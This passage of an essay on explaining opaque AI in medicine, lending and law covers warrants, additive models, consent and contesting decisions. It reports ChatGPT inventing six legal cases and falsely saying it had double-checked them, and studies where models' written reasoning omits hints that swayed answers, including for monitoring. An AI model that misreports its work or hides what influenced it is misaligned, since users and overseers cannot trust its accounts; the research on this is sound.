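A bank could avoid approximation by reporting the whole calculation, but Berman shows why that seldom helps. He imagines a bank that uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each run the data through a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote. A faithful explanation would begin by saying that 88 of the 100 trees voted against the applicant. Tree 1 did so because she had no checking account, had asked for 8,724 or less, had been in her job for between four and seven years, and met about ten further conditions. The explanation would then move on to tree 2. It would report exactly what produced the output, but nobody could use it to judge whether the rejection was reasonable.

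### Why a contribution is not yet a reason

Suppose the rejected applicant learns that her low income raised the score by 0.2. In Toulmin's terms, she has data but no warrant, because no general rule connects her income to the conclusion. She will probably supply one herself, such as "people with low incomes default more often", which would be the wrong rule at Bank B.

In his 2024 workshop paper *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, Berman argues that some kinds of model have this gap and others do not. His example is a program that uses people's taste in music to predict whether they are introverted. If the program is a neural network, LIME might single out Sam's preference for danceable music, which is 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the network might have learned that people with a score of exactly 0.34 tend to be introverted, or that everyone below some threshold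 does. It might also have combined danceability with loudness and other features in a way that no short sentence could express. LIME and SHAP cannot show which of these the network learned, so Berman concludes that they cannot provide a warrant.

He contrasts this with a linear additive model, in which each feature has a fixed weight:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* measures how far a person is above or below average on one feature, each *b* is the weight the model learned for that feature, and *b₀* is a constant. A positive score means "extraverted" and a negative one "introverted". Suppose *b₀* is zero and the weights are −0.4 for energetic music, 0.2 for danceable music and 0.6 for loud music. Sam scores 1.5, −1 and 0.5 on these features, so the contributions are −0.6, −0.2 and 0.3. They add up to −0.5, so the program classifies Sam as introverted.

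The program can now give its strongest ground, that Sam likes energetic music. If the user doesn't see why that matters, it can add the general rule that people who like energetic music are more likely to be introverted. It can give this rule because it assigns energetic music the same weight for everybody, regardless of what else they listen to. In a neural network, the effect of liking energetic music may depend on a person's other tastes, so there may be no such general rule.

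Berman calls these rules faithful to what the model has learned, but they need the qualification "other things being equal", because a weight gives the effect of one feature when the others stay the same. If people who like energetic music nearly always like loud music too, they could be slightly more extraverted than average even though the weight for energetic music is negative. Without the qualification, the rule would then describe the model correctly but be false about people.

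If a rule can be stated, people can reject it. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who read "patients with asthma are at lower risk" would immediately ask why. Berman notes that people leave most warrants unstated, since anyone who hears "it's cold, so let's close the window" can infer the warrant. He thinks leaving them unstated is riskier with AI, because a system may have learned patterns that people would never guess.

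Since 2020, the Swedish public employment service has used a neural network to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months, and the prediction determines what support the tool recommends. Caseworkers see a list of ten factors that influenced each assessment, such as the length of unemployment and the city of residence. The list does not show how each factor affected the prediction, and one caseworker told interviewers that you sometimes cannot understand "what tilts the scale". With an additive model, she could have seen, for example, that living in a particular city lowered the predicted chance of a job, and she could then have disputed it.

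Berman's claim that opaque models cannot supply warrants may be a little too strong. A hospital could alter the edges of thousands of regions and find that more irregular ones nearly always get higher scores. That would be a general rule about the software, though one found by experiment, and there may be no such rule if the features interact. When Berman wrote his workshop paper, no one had shown that arguments of this kind lead to better decisions. In his later thesis, orthopaedic surgeons found explanations built this way informative and could interpret them correctly.

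### Reasons that language models write out

Language models can write complete arguments, including general rules, but these may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. Berman describes two American lawyers who submitted a brief in 2023 citing six cases they had found with ChatGPT, none of which existed. When they asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in the standard legal databases. Walton recommends asking for backup evidence, as the lawyers did, but ChatGPT gave them only another plausible, false claim.

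ChatGPT wrote that reply after it had given its answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, so the text can at least influence the answer. To test whether the reasoning omits anything, researchers add something to the prompt that is likely to influence the answer, then check whether it appears in the reasoning.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and used a separate language model to judge whether the reasoning openly relied on it. The reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 switches. The rate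 was 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for the supposed earlier answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

These figures depend heavily on how acknowledgement is counted. Young also used a looser test, which accepted any telltale phrase and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, and it gave 82.6 percent overall and 97.3 percent for the professor. So the reasoning usually mentions the professor, but often without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, Young's stricter test gave 74.8 percent, whereas he reports that Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39 percent. He attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. In some cases where the reasoning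 doesn't acknowledge the hint, the hint may not have influenced the answer, because a model can change its answer for an unrelated reason and land on the hinted option by chance.

People who see only a model's final answer learn less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, from 12 models with published weights. In 55.4 percent of them, the preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8 percent neither did. Someone who read only the final answer would therefore have learned about the hint in roughly a third of cases.

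Omissions like these could mislead the radiologist. Suppose the referral letter says that the patient's family doctor suspects cancer, and a language model reads the letter along with the scan. The model recommends a biopsy and mentions only an irregular edge. If it would not have recommended the biopsy without the letter, the radiologist may count the doctor's suspicion twice by treating the recommendation as independent support for it.

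An explanation can omit one influence and still be accurate about the others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. It also warns that searching the reasoning for mentions of the hint can mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. This seems right, since several things can contribute to one answer. But a partial list of influences is not enough for someone who needs to know whether two opinions are independent.

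Written reasoning can also contain errors that it does not acknowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers containing a plainly illogical step that the model had not acknowledged, and asked the same models, in a separate conversation, to identify illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged a step in all 13 of its answers in which people had confirmed such an error. The paper says results like this suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. That inference looks weak, because Claude also flagged steps in 40 of the other 56 answers.

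According to Young, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model further to get answers right made its written reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off, while Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued that such reasoning can still be very informative for people who monitor a model, even if it is not a faithful record. Both can be right, because a company watching for dangerous behaviour benefits if the text often reveals it, whereas a patient wants to know the grounds of one particular recommendation.

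The radiologist can still use what a model writes about the scan as an argument, because she can check its claims whether or not they influenced the recommendation. If the claims hold up, she has reasons for a biopsy that she can give her colleague. The evidence is in the scan, in features such as the edge of the region, and the persuasiveness of the model's writing adds nothing to it. She should also look for features that point the other way, because a model that can find something worrying to write about almost any region will seldom mention them.

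### Whether people meet the same standard

People also give reasons that did not influence their decisions. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Berman gives the example of a doctor who recommends surgery on intuition but tells the patient that studies support it, because "I just have a strong feeling" would sound unprofessional. If patients accept such explanations from doctors, Zerilli and colleagues' charge of a double standard seems fair.

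*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating human step-by-step reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning, since it can produce new information, and that it resembles the quick, intuitive thinking people often rely on. It also argues that it is odd to expect models to solve problems that most people could not reason through without mistakes. Even if all this is right, reasoning is separate from reporting one's reasons, as it was for the shoppers, so a model's text may not report the grounds of its answer.

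The comparison with people would show a double standard only if people were free to invent their reasons, and they are not when much depends on a decision. Oliver's caseworker was wrong to give him a ground that was not the real one. Berman notes that many countries require public authorities to explain their decisions, partly so that nobody has to guess the true reasons and partly so that others can review them. The same demand can apply to software. Anyone without access to the grounds of a judgement should say so and not present an argument as an explanation. A hospital could follow this rule by labelling the software's paragraph "points to check" instead of "why the system recommends a biopsy".

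Colleagues also have some idea of what sways a doctor, such as fatigue or a senior consultant's opinion, and can ask about it. But how often a language model's reasoning reveals an influence varies greatly between models, and may also depend on the kind of influence in ways people would not expect. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logical puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A radiologist who had seen only the first figure would greatly underestimate how much the reasoning leaves out.

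### Discovery and justification

How a conclusion was reached matters less when someone can support it independently. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which they show it is acceptable. Duede argues that opacity is a problem only when scientists treat a network's output as a finding. If the output merely suggests where to look, they can justify what they find by other means.

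One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its algebraic ones, but had no clear idea how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so a connection seemed likely. They then found that three of the measurements affected the predictions most. They formed a conjecture from these three, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof does not refer to the network, and its validity does not depend on where the idea came from.

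A critic could object that finding the three measurements was itself a way of explaining the network, so its opacity was an obstacle after all. Duede replies that the mathematicians already understood all the inputs and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. The method saved them time but played no part in the proof.

Duede's other case is the prediction of where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede holds that the improved theory is justified by physical principles, by how well it explains aftershocks and by its own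 predictions. This case is less clear-cut than the knot case because there is no proof. If researchers accepted the theory because it agreed with the network, they would again be relying on an opaque source, so they have to test it against actual earthquakes.

The scan software can play a similar part. If its flag makes the radiologist look again and she finds an irregular edge that she had missed, she can justify the biopsy by the edge alone. If she finds nothing, she has only the flag and must again rely on the software's record.

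### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the clearest examples of an opaque source producing something that others can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

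Many of the manuscripts, but not all, come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument must be written in this formal language, and Lean tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The rules are the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a mathematician can accept the result without knowing anything about the model. She does rely on the checking program, but experts know the principles on which it works, while nobody knows this about the model. The check also works for proofs too long for a person to survey.

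People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Suppose someone proves in Lean that every object of a certain kind has some property, but a mistake in the definition means that no such objects exist. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would be true but worthless. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses that a successful check doesn't make a proof easy to understand.

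The manuscripts without a Lean version have weaker support. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had one shortly after the release. OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more. Three withdrawals out of 722 do not show that the error rate is low, since specialists had had only a day to read the manuscripts.

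Confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for checking it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts commented, the company considered at least five likely to be correct but concluded that one it had been confident about was wrong.

An unchecked manuscript still gives its readers much more than a flag gives the radiologist, because it sets out an argument in which a specialist can find a faulty sign and say exactly what is wrong. A person who believes the theorem is relying on the model's track record until specialists have checked the proof, after which she can rely on the proof itself.

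Whether a model's account of its own thinking is faithful hardly matters once a proof has passed such a check. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August 2026, and thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes its statement that each came with a Lean proof and the model's narration of how it reached the solution. If a narration were invented, the theorem would be just as certain. It might still matter to historians of mathematics and to the people whose ideas the model had used, because a Lean check doesn't establish novelty or credit. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of the model's results combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, which made it less novel than it first appeared.

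Few professional judgements can be checked in this way. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians fix the definitions and rules in advance, whereas whether a shadow on a scan is cancer depends on the tissue. The radiologist's nearest equivalent is the laboratory's examination of the biopsy sample, whose result also doesn't depend on what prompted the biopsy. But the patient has to decide whether to have the biopsy before that result is available.

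## What a professional must be able to tell a client

The patient in the biopsy case has to decide before there are any laboratory results, so she depends on what the radiologist tells her. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's *informed consent*, meaning she agrees to a procedure after learning what it involves. Many also aim at *shared decision-making*, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes her aims and values, and they weigh the options together. The radiologist can hardly do her part if the main thing she can report is a conclusion nobody can explain.

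### The conflict between accuracy and shared decisions

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque AI conflicts with *patient-centred medicine*. On this ideal, doctors should treat patients as people with their own values and circumstances, and as equal partners in decisions about their care. A doctor who uses software as an aid can still ask a patient what she cares about and look for a treatment that suits her. The difficulty is with equal partnership, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

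1. A doctor who knows of a source that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than she is ought, other things being equal, to bring her verdict into line with it.
2. Some AI systems will eventually surpass doctors in all these respects.
3. Many of those systems will be opaque, so nobody will be able to explain why they reach their conclusions.
4. So a doctor who follows such a system cannot explain to her patient why she recommends what she does.
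5. Equal partnership requires the doctor and the patient to share the relevant information, including the reasons for a recommendation, and to deliberate about it together.
6. So a doctor who meets her obligation to follow the system fails to treat her patient as an equal partner.

Bjerring and Busch illustrate this with two cases about a patient called Mary. In one, a very accurate network with access to millions of patients' records estimates that she has a 92 percent chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. It relies on hundreds of variables, in combinations that medical science cannot explain. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can say only that the network is usually right. In the other case, a network that ranks treatments for this cancer places removing both breasts far above the hormonal treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects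 of each treatment but cannot explain why the network ranked the hormonal one so low.

In the risk case, an explanation of the network might not answer Mary's question. When she asks "Why is my risk so high?", she may be asking what causes the danger, and a network learns correlations, which may not be causes. Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that combines factors such as coffee consumption, distance to work and holidays in Italy. A doctor who could list these factors would know more about the network but still not know what threatened Mary's health.

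Her question about the hormonal treatment is harder to set aside, because the answer could change her decision. The treatment may seldom work on tumours like hers, or many patients in the records may have stopped taking the tablets because of the side effects. If many patients did stop, and Mary is determined to carry on, she has reason to discount the ranking. Without an explanation, she cannot find out whether they did.

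### Whether a doctor must follow the more accurate system

Bjerring and Busch compare the doctor to a general practitioner who adopts a specialist's reading of an MRI scan. They allow that other considerations, such as a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care, can override the obligation. Lange's view that the output is one reason among others would weaken the obligation further. A doctor who adds the output to her own evidence can still share that evidence with the patient. The radiologist who knows about an old scar could do this, but Mary's doctor has no evidence of his own about her risk.

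Whether a system surpasses doctors also depends on the information and resources the doctors had. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 comparison in which a network that recommended referrals for eye disease had an error rate of 5.5 percent, against 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. They note that clinicians came considerably closer to the network when they could also see the patient's history and clinical notes. Prince and Savulescu's *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* mentions a more recent Microsoft system that was four times more accurate than experienced physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or chatbots. To show that a doctor ought to defer, a test would have to compare the system with a doctor who has her usual resources and has examined the patient.

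Still, it would be unwise to base the case for explanation on doctors being more accurate than AI systems. If the systems keep improving, they will become the more accurate ones for more and more decisions, and patients will still have questions about those decisions.

### What patients need to know in order to consent

The most common reply to Bjerring and Busch is that their standard for sharing information is too high. Patients consent to drugs such as lithium although nobody knows how they work, and London made the same point about medicine in general. Prince and Savulescu claim that opacity is far more routine in medicine than critics realise, citing, among others, Kawamleh, who argued in 2023 against requiring explainability in health care. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares a treatment to a hammer. We ask whether the person using the hammer did a good job, not how it works, and patients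 similarly care how a treatment will affect their well-being and autonomy.

One view is that a patient needs to know the risks, benefits and alternatives. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, reports the opinion that patients have traditionally had a right to know what technology a doctor will use and its benefits, risks and costs, but not exactly how it works.

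Bjerring and Busch answer that when a doctor doesn't understand a new blood test, somebody else in medicine usually does. They add that even if nobody can explain how a drug works, the doctor knows the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials, how the researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. She can use these facts to answer some of the patient's questions, or at least to make an informed guess.

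But a doctor can know facts of this kind about software too. Prince and Savulescu suggest that a professional, not necessarily the doctor, could learn a system's accuracy, the data its developers trained it on, the range of its outputs, its limits and how to monitor it for decline. Although the radiologist cannot explain the flag, she could then say how many patients took part in the validation tests, whether they resembled this patient and how often a flag turned out to be cancer. Most patients would find that easier to follow than an account of a neural network.

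A trial of lithium tests one claim, that the drug helps people with a certain condition, and the doctor can see that her patient has that condition. When a program chooses among treatments, however, each choice is a new claim about a particular patient. A trial of the program can show that patients do better on average when doctors follow it, but not which facts about a patient led to the program's choice. Mary could reasonably consent to treatment based on such a trial, but she would be agreeing to a policy that works for most people and would have little evidence about whether she was an exception.

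### Explaining as part of care

A doctor's explanation can also benefit the patient. Chan, whom Prince and Savulescu cite, argued in 2023 that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and that this requires being able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. A patient who gets bad news without reasons may refuse to believe it and put off treatment. A patient with side effects may stop treatment unless she understands why it is worth continuing. Treating patients with respect also includes letting them ask questions and giving them informative answers.

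Prince and Savulescu base the claim about effective care partly on research indicating that patients are more likely to follow a plan if the doctor answers all their questions. They describe a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque system recommends medication that substantially reduced pain in 70 percent of patients, though nobody can say why it works. Her doctor prefers a treatment that has a 50 percent chance of success and comes with an explanation. After so many years without answers, she might value the explanation more than the better odds, or she might just want the pain to stop. Prince and Savulescu conclude that an opaque system must be at least as accurate as a doctor, that this is not always enough to justify using it, and that the choice here should be hers.

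Explanations could even improve her odds. Suppose that each treatment helps only people who complete it, and that 60 percent of patients complete the unexplained one and 95 percent the explained one. The chances of relief are then:

unexplained: 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

explained: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475

So the apparently worse treatment would help more people. If 80 percent completed the unexplained treatment, its figure would rise to 0.56 and it would help more people instead. The calculation also assumes that the 70 and 50 percent describe patients who completed treatment. If the researchers counted everyone who started, their figures already include the people who gave up, and multiplying by the completion rate would count them twice.

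Chan would permit doctors to rely on opaque systems in only two situations. The first is when the doctor can confirm the output herself, as a writer confirms a spellchecker's suggestion by looking at the word. The second is when the patient's condition is so desperate that she has little to lose. This seems too strict for the biopsy. The radiologist cannot confirm the flag by looking at the scan, but the biopsy can confirm it with a modest burden on the patient. The restriction is more plausible for the removal of both breasts, which a surgeon cannot undo if the recommendation was wrong.

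### Why a prediction does not settle what to do

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two positions. On the *Validation View*, a doctor may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. On the *Explanation View*, she also needs a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output. Holm grants that validation can give a doctor good reason to think a system is right. He holds that the demand for an explanation comes from shared decision-making, in which the doctor has to discuss the evidence as well as believe it.

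He also argues that no output, however accurate, can settle what to do by itself. A decision about treatment also needs premises about what the patient values. A patient he calls Hannah might reject the treatment with the best results because it would end an activity that matters a great deal to her.

This is true, but it supports the Explanation View less than it may seem to. Even a perfectly explained prediction would not settle Hannah's decision. Her doctor has to ask what she cares about, and can do so whether or not anyone understands the network.

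In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that a treatment decision must fit the patient's values, and that the doctor must make reasons available that let the patient see that it does. They think this holds even if an AI system is demonstrably reliable and the doctor is therefore justified in believing its factual claims.

In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and hopes to live until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Bob, her doctor, thinks chemotherapy would be better for her, but an opaque system recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. The system's developers trained it to maximise *quality-adjusted life-years*, a measure that counts time in poor health for less than time in good health. Suppose that palliative care would give Alice four months at a quality of 0.8, and chemotherapy seven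 months at 0.4. In quality-adjusted months, that makes:

palliative care: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2

chemotherapy: 7 × 0.4 = 2.8

The system recommends palliative care, although only chemotherapy would let Alice meet her granddaughter. Bob doesn't have the figures behind this recommendation. For all he knows, the system recommends palliative care because chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive for six months either, or because it would cause pain that she would find unbearable. If he follows or ignores the recommendation without knowing the reason, he risks making a choice for her that depends on her priorities.

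Muralidharan and colleagues add that a patient needs more than a good reason to trust her doctor. They imagine a doctor who tells his patient that he has known her for thirty years and that this option is best for her. He is right, and she has good reason to believe him, but he has still made her decision for her.

They do not think transparency solves the problem. A list of the weights the system gave to Alice's test results would not show her how palliative care fits her hopes. They propose a hypothetical "Justifiable AI" that would make the values at stake explicit. Some of what Alice needs is simpler. A system could report how long she would probably live on each treatment and how much discomfort to expect, without combining them into a recommendation. She and Bob could then compare the options even if nobody knew how the network made its predictions, as long as someone had tested each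 kind of prediction.

The same approach works for the biopsy. The figure of one in six covers all the regions that the software flags, including those where radiologists also see something suspicious. This radiologist and her colleague see nothing, so she should use the hospital's record of the software's flags that radiologists disagreed with. Suppose one in ten of those regions turned out to be cancerous. A patient who thinks missing a cancer is twenty times as bad as a needless biopsy should have the biopsy, because one in ten is well above the earlier threshold of just under 5 percent. A frail patient who dreads the procedure might think missing a cancer is only eight times as bad. Her threshold is 1/9, or about 11 percent, so she may reasonably prefer to wait, and both patients can justify their decisions with the same opaque output.

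### Two conversations with the patient

If the radiologist has only the software's record to go on, she might say something like this:

"A computer program marked a small region on your scan. A colleague and I have looked at it, and neither of us can see anything wrong. But when the program has marked something that our doctors couldn't see, it has been cancer about one time in ten. I can't tell you what it picked up, and neither can the people who made it. A biopsy would probably show whether it's cancer. It hurts and carries a small risk, and about nine times out of ten it will find no cancer. We could also scan you again in a few months, but if this is cancer, it may grow in the meantime."

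Now suppose that the flag made her look again, and she found the irregular edge that she had missed:

"There is a small region here with an uneven edge, and it wasn't on last year's scan. A computer program drew my attention to it, but I can see it myself and show you. New regions that look like this are often cancerous, though some are harmless. I think we should take a sample. Taking one hurts and carries a small risk. We could instead scan you again in a few months to see whether the region has changed."

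Both conversations cover the risks, benefits and alternatives, which is what the critics of Bjerring and Busch say the patient needs. The table shows how the radiologist could answer some other questions.

| Patient's question | From the software's record | From the findings in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with my scan? | Nothing that a doctor can see | It shows a new region with an uneven edge |
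| How likely is it to be cancer? | About one in ten | She can give a figure only if studies provide one for regions like this |
| Could it be my old scar? | She can say only if the tests included patients with scars | She can check whether the region lies on the scar |
| Would another doctor agree? | Another doctor can check the record but sees nothing on the scan | Another doctor can look at the edge |
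| Why did this happen to me? | She cannot say | She usually cannot say either |

A patient who mainly wants to know her chances may be content with the program's record, which is the better evidence about probability. But the findings are better evidence about her particular scan, so a patient who suspects, reasonably, that the program has mistaken a scar for a tumour will not be content with the record alone.

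A doctor who passes on an opaque system's prediction should say how much of her confidence in it comes from the patient's symptoms and how much from the system's record. Prince and Savulescu describe a system that predicts a 70 percent chance of a heart attack within three months and recommends beta blockers. The doctor passes on the recommendation and justifies it by the patient's age and symptoms, including neck and jaw pain and swollen ankles. Prince and Savulescu accept this because the doctor has checked the recommendation against medical standards. But if the patient's age and symptoms alone suggested a risk of 20 percent, they would not justify telling her that it was 70.

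Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that post-hoc explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions even if the explanations don't reproduce the system's exact reasoning. Bjerring, who wrote the earlier argument with Busch, therefore now sees some use in imperfect explanations. One common kind is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Holm reports that these maps show where the system responded but not what it responded to, and that doctors tend to assume it noticed what they would have noticed. The radiologist could safely tell her patient that the program responded to this part of the scan, but not that it saw an uneven edge.

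### What patients want to hear

Patients differ in how much they want to know. Bjerring and Busch assume for the sake of argument that patients value shared decisions, but they cite 2008 research showing that people with cancer vary in how much they want to take part in them. Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality* reports that between 22 and 58 percent of people in the EU find health information difficult to understand, and warns that technical detail about algorithms often overloads them. An accurate account of a network could therefore leave a patient less able to decide. The radiologist would do better to begin with what the flag means for the patient and add more if she asks.

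What a professional must be able to explain also depends on the kind of decision. Prince and Savulescu cite research in which people were generally concerned about using opaque AI to allocate donated livers. They suggest that a patient who doesn't get a liver will want to know why, because the choice compares her with others and depends on views about fairness as well as on predictions. She would be unlikely to suspect that a doctor had chosen her blood-pressure tablets on those grounds.

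Bjerring and Busch also worry that a doctor who expects her patient to distrust an unexplained recommendation might offer a less effective treatment that she can explain. They link explanation with trust by quoting Binns and colleagues' remark that explanations can affect trust. But the experiments by Binns and colleagues measured whether people thought algorithmic decisions were just, so they are weak evidence about how patients respond to a doctor they already know.

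Hiding the software would be a bad way to keep a patient's trust. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see secrecy in health care as disrespectful, arrogant, paternalistic or self-interested. In the biopsy case, hiding the software would also mislead the patient, who would assume that the radiologist had seen something.

If patients know about the software, they can also refuse it. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* argues that patients should decide whether and how doctors use AI in their care. A patient who agrees to an opaque system would then "consent to uninformed consent", choosing to accept the gap in her knowledge. This seems acceptable, since patients may also leave a decision to their doctor. The paper also argues that she accepts some responsibility if the output harms her,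 but this doesn't follow. She cannot test the software or find out when it fails, whereas the hospital and the manufacturer can.

### A lawyer advising on a settlement

Clients of other professionals face similar choices. Suppose that a woman is suing a builder for £100,000, and he offers her £45,000 to settle. If she goes to court and loses, she will have to pay £30,000 in costs. Her lawyer uses software that predicts the outcome from past judgments, and it gives her a 60 percent chance of winning. The expected value of going to court is:

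0.6 × £100,000 − 0.4 × £30,000 = £48,000

That is £3,000 more than the offer. The lawyer can explain this without knowing how the software works, and can also say how often its predictions have been right in disputes of this kind. The client can then decide whether she could bear to lose £30,000.

The software's estimate needs to be precise, however, because going to court has the higher expected value only if the client's chance of winning is above about 58 percent. If the software estimates 60 percent and the lawyer cannot say whether the true chance might be 55, the lawyer and client cannot use the estimate to tell which option is worth more.

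The client will probably ask why her chance isn't higher. An explanation is more useful to her than to the patient, because a lawyer can change a case, while nothing the radiologist says can change whether the tissue is cancerous. If the prediction is low because nobody has produced the original contract, the client can search for it. If the 60 percent is unexplained, she won't know what she can do besides accept or reject the offer.

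The lawyer can also read the contract and the earlier judgments herself and write out an argument that the client and another lawyer can examine, an alternative the radiologist often lacks. If she thinks the case is much stronger than the software's figure indicates, she should tell her client both assessments and what each is based on. She should not present the software's figure as her own legal analysis.

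### What professionals need for themselves

Most of this debate is about what doctors owe to patients. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, instead ask what transparency does for doctors. They define critical engagement as people examining each other's reasons and revising their own beliefs accordingly, and they argue that a doctor can do something similar with a transparent system.

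In their example, a doctor prefers one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are genetically predisposed to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If the system had made one of its rare mistakes about ethnicity, she could have noticed that too. An opaque system might have led her to the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing she could use for the next patient.

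If the system is opaque, a doctor who disagrees with it must either keep to her own judgement, knowing that the system is more likely to be right, or give up her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think that she may lose some of her integrity if she defers to the system. They draw on Bernard Williams, who argued that requiring people to act against their convictions alienates them from their own actions.

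The point about integrity seems overstated. A doctor who defers to the system because it has a better record is acting on her own judgement about which source is more likely to be right. People do this whenever they take advice from someone who knows more, and few feel alienated by it. It is more worrying that she cannot learn from the disagreement. If she is wrong about a scan and never finds out why, she will probably make the same mistake again.

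There is some evidence that doctors and researchers can learn from AI outputs that come with explanations. Lim and colleagues cite a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients who had received a form of heart and lung support. The model associated those outcomes with creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and this led to a new score for selecting patients for the treatment. Lim and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to rely too much on automated systems, although the effect depended on the type of explanation and the field. Jabbour and colleagues found no improvement when clinicians did not really understand what the explanations implied.

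Practitioners disagree about how much explainability matters. Lim and colleagues describe interviews in which an emergency practitioner wanted to know the reason for a diagnosis so they could decide whether to investigate further. Another study of emergency clinicians found fewer concerns about explainability, and in a third, pathologists considered transparency less important. In emergencies, examining a system's reasons may also take more time than it is worth to the doctor.

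Lim and colleagues regard critical engagement as one reason to prefer transparent systems. A hospital has to weigh that reason against any loss of accuracy, so they don't rule out opaque systems. They count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the system works. It must also be in plain language, since one that only an engineer can follow doesn't help a doctor. A radiologist who learned from such an explanation what the software had detected could look for it on later scans and point it out to patients.

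## What a person needs in order to contest an unexplained conclusion

A patient who doubts the radiologist's recommendation can decline the biopsy, but a loan applicant cannot decline a refusal. If she thinks the bank is wrong, she has to persuade the bank, a regulator or a court to change the decision, and for that she needs an argument. Suppose the bank reasons as follows:

1. The model refuses this applicant.
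2. The model is usually right.
3. So the bank should refuse her.

Like an appeal to an expert, this argument is defeasible, so the applicant can accept that it has some force and still defeat it. What she needs to know depends on which part she challenges.

### Three ways to attack an argument

Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, distinguishes three kinds of attack on an argument. A *rebutting* attack is directed at the conclusion, and an *undermining* attack is directed at a premise. An *undercutting* attack grants the premises but disputes that they support the conclusion in this case. A consideration that succeeds in any of these ways is a *defeater*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with the distinction between rebutting and undercutting.

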